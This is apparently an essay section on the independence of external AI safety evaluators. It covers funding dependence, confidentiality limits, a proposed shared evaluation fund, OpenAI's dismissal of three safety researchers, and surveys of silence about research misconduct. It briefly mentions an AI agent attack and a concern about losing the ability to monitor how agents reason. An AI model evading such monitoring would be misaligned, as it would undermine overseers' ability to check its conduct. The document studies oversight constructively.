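Evaluators who fall out with one developer have few others to work with. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the evaluation field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Researchers may move between evaluators and developers several times in a career, so one who accuses a developer may be accusing a future employer or a friend's team.

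The rules for embedded evaluators could make this dependence worse. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that developers and evaluators have discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, to stop trade secrets from reaching rivals. But an evaluation organisation with six suitable people, all embedded at one developer, would have nobody working elsewhere if that developer ended the arrangement.

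Evaluators who own shares in a developer could also lose money by reporting it. Brundage and colleagues note that many people with the relevant expertise own shares in AI developers. They recommend that the lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company under audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose any stake they have. Disclosure tells readers about the conflict but does not remove it. Charnock and colleagues oppose a blanket ban on people with past ties to the industry because it would exclude many of those who understand the tests.

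### Confidentiality, legal risk and doubts about authorities

Confidentiality agreements add a legal risk to the commercial one. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Sources told Reuters that as recently as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence a few weeks earlier.

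Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators, but that evaluators control their conclusions and what they publish if it has worked with them before. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Under Anthropic's policy, new evaluators are in the weakest position, because they have to earn the company's trust before they can publish freely.

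Even where the law would override a confidentiality agreement, an evaluator may not want to test this in court. Legal protection for outsiders is patchy, particularly against a developer that does not employ them. Charnock and colleagues warn that perceived legal risk alone can lead evaluators to narrow their tests or soften their conclusions.

An evaluator may also doubt that an authority would achieve much. The EU AI Office has few safety staff, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that even an authority with legal powers can struggle to get documents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies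 of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

The same case is also evidence that an authority will act. The state sued within about four months of the attack, partly over OpenAI's public assurances about its tests. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, and an official may give much lower priority to a complaint about one sentence in a system card, with no victim and no news coverage.

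### Making evaluators less dependent

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Kalkar and colleagues set out in detail how a compulsory pool could work:

1. A law requires developers to pay a fee in advance, scaled to the amount of evaluation their models need.
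2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither developers nor evaluators have a role in governing it.
3. Evaluators bid for work by submitting test plans. An independent committee oversees the choice, which compares prices only among bidders with the right expertise and security.
4. The developer can object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but can't choose a replacement.
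5. The fund pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages, such as delivering evidence that others can inspect. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The plan also sets aside money for repeating disputed tests. Neither the companies that pay into the fund nor the original evaluator could block a repeat test. In the break-in example, this money could pay another evaluator to rerun the 50 attempts and review the 11 exclusions.

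Scholl objects to one version of this reform, assigning evaluators at random. This stops developers from shopping for a lenient evaluator, but it also removes the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Kalkar and colleagues try to avoid this problem with a plan that would give more work to evaluators whose past evaluations passed quality reviews. The plan depends on those reviews being good, and they acknowledge that many of the necessary institutions do not yet exist.

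A voluntary pool would be easier to start but would leave the developers in control of its future. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's moderation of posts, has this problem. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, so it can't dismiss board members directly, but the board still relies on Meta for further payments.

Paying evaluators through a pool also doesn't guarantee them access to the model. A developer that cannot choose its evaluator could still give it an unhelpful contact and a slow connection, so the law would need to specify access as well as payment. Another drawback, according to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law.

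Evaluators can refuse developers' money without waiting for legislation. This removes the fear of losing a fee and makes their criticism more credible. They still need developers to give them access, and someone else has to pay their staff. Donors may have their own ties to the industry, and charitable funding may not cover continuous assessments of every major developer.

Using several evaluators for each model would address the lack of access more directly. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for this, with each group getting the same access as the developer's own safety staff. If three evaluators each had an independent 30% chance of seeing evidence of misreporting, the chance that at least one would see it would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss a complaint from two groups, or to work out which evaluator had complained to an authority.

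That calculation is too optimistic if the developer shows all three evaluators the same selected material, because they would then miss the same things. Several evaluators with different kinds of access would therefore be more useful than three that run similar tests on the same checkpoint. Each evaluator may also assume that another will speak up, and a developer with three reports can quote only the most favorable one unless it has to publish or cite them all.

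### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

Outside evaluators rely on a developer's staff to explain records and point out what is missing. OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026 (date from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). None of them appears to have accused the company of publishing false safety results, but the dispute over their dismissal could affect how openly other employees talk to evaluators.

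Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor how its AI agents reason.

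Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had once given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive.

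OpenAI said on 9 October that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their open letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said they had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI did not publicly identify the further breach.

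Later in October, The Wall Street Journal described the investigation behind the dismissals. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and in September its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with an outside researcher. Balesni said the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, was the leaker.

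Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information. METR had contracted him to help analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, and has since hired him. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

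The two sides still disagree about whether confidential information left the company and whether OpenAI's stated reasons were its real ones. Outsiders cannot settle either question from what the company has published. The disappearing messages make this harder, because the missing text can no longer be used as evidence for or against the researchers. The researchers' letter also suggests that the rules were unclear at the time. According to Financial Express, the letter describes OpenAI as developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation.

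### What the dispute could do to evaluators' sources

Suppose an evaluator in the break-in example asks an engineer why the developer excluded 11 successes. The engineer knows that a manager proposed the exclusion rule after seeing the total. If she feels safe, she might tell the evaluator, who would then have a good reason to suspect misreporting. If she fears that the company will search her phone and call the conversation a leak, she may refer the evaluator to a spokesperson. The evaluator would still have a discrepancy but would not get the best evidence of what the developer knew.

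Charnock and colleagues had already warned that employees might censor themselves around embedded evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. CNBC quotes Balesni as saying they also worried about the company searching their personal phones. Both men have a stake in the dispute, and nobody appears to have surveyed OpenAI's remaining staff, so the size of the effect is unknown.

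The effect could be real even if OpenAI's account is true. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated against safety advocates would have strong reasons to deny it, so a denial can't reassure employees much. Employees also can't learn where the limits are from a breach that the company won't describe, so a cautious employee would probably avoid even some conversations that OpenAI would have allowed.

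Written rules on what employees may tell evaluators, and through which channels, would reduce this uncertainty. Anthropic took a step in this direction in October, when it admitted METR staff and said employees should share information with them, except for certain categories such as model architectures. Before starting work, an evaluator can ask the developer to give all relevant staff a similar instruction. The developer may still be able to read messages sent through approved channels, so the evaluator should also offer private interviews if the contract allows them.

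The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it named METR as one of its four assessors. OpenAI offered narrower access than its chief executive had promised, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

### What surveys of researchers found

Medical research offers better figures on silence and retaliation than AI does. The best-known figures come from *Repairing research integrity* (2008), for which Sandra Titus and colleagues asked 4,298 NIH-funded scientists about suspected misconduct in their own departments. Of the 2,212 who replied, 164 described a total of 201 suspected cases over three years that met the federal definition of misconduct. Someone had reported about 58% of these cases to the institution, and about 37% had gone unreported.

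Titus and colleagues then estimated how many suspected cases NIH-funded scientists might observe nationwide. Their estimate was about 2,300 a year, even assuming that the scientists who didn't reply had seen nothing. ORI was receiving about 24 investigation reports a year from institutions, roughly 1% of that number. Some of the suspicions were presumably wrong, and institutions could dismiss others before a full investigation, but the gap is large enough to show that official counts may include only a small share of suspected cases.

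These scientists worked alongside the people they suspected and had a designated office to report to. Outside AI evaluators usually have neither advantage, so they probably see fewer cases and may report a smaller share of them. But they don't have to accuse a colleague, which may make reporting easier. The study supports the claim that many people don't report misconduct they suspect, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage in AI.

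In *Consequences of Whistleblowing for the Whistleblower in Misconduct in Science Cases* (1995), James Lubalin and colleagues surveyed people who had reported scientific misconduct. Of the 68 who responded, about two-thirds described at least one negative consequence. The most common were counter-allegations and pressure to drop the allegation. Roughly one in ten had lost a job or failed to get a contract renewed. Most still said they would report again.

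The sample was small and is more than thirty years old. It came from cases known to ORI, so it left out anyone whose institution had suppressed the complaint. An AI evaluator could easily face pressure and counter-allegations, and losing access would be the closest equivalent of losing a contract. But the proportions are weak evidence of how often developers would retaliate, because a university dealing with its own employee has different powers and concerns from a company dealing with an outside organisation.

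Biostatisticians who advise other researchers are a closer match for AI evaluators. They see the data, depend on people who want a particular answer, and often hope to work with them again. For *Researcher Requests for Inappropriate Analysis and Reporting* (2018), Min Qi Wang and colleagues contacted 522 of these biostatisticians and received 390 usable responses about the previous five years. About 24% had been asked to remove or alter data records to better support a hypothesis, and the same share had been asked not to mention important missing data. About 30% had been asked to interpret results according to expectations instead of the actual findings, and 3% had been asked to falsify a result's statistical significance.

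The survey counted requests, so it doesn't show how many statisticians agreed or how many told anyone. But it shows that improper pressure can be fairly common even in a field with clear rules and experienced professionals. A developer that asks an evaluator to reclassify inconvenient successes, or to leave out how short the test was, would be making the same kind of request. An evaluator who only runs a test and sends off the result is less likely to face such pressure than a statistician who helps write the paper, while an embedded evaluator who negotiates redactions is more likely to face it.

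Newer surveys have found similar results. Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in all fields in the Netherlands, and 6,813 completed the questionnaire. Using a method that hid individual answers to encourage honesty, they estimated that about 8% had fabricated or falsified data at least once in the previous three years. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and academics under pressure to publish have different motives from a company's safety team. The survey therefore doesn't show how often AI developers misreport results, but it is a reason not to assume that misreporting is negligible just because few people report it.

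*On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (Serge Horbach and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey with 1,126 respondents at eight European universities to examine who stays silent. Witnesses' accounts suggested that seniority and job security affected both whether they reported misconduct and whether the university acted. This finding probably applies to AI evaluators better than any of the percentages do. A junior evaluator on a short contract, whose employer needs the developer's permission to run another evaluation, has much the same reasons to stay silent as a junior researcher whose professor decides on their next contract.
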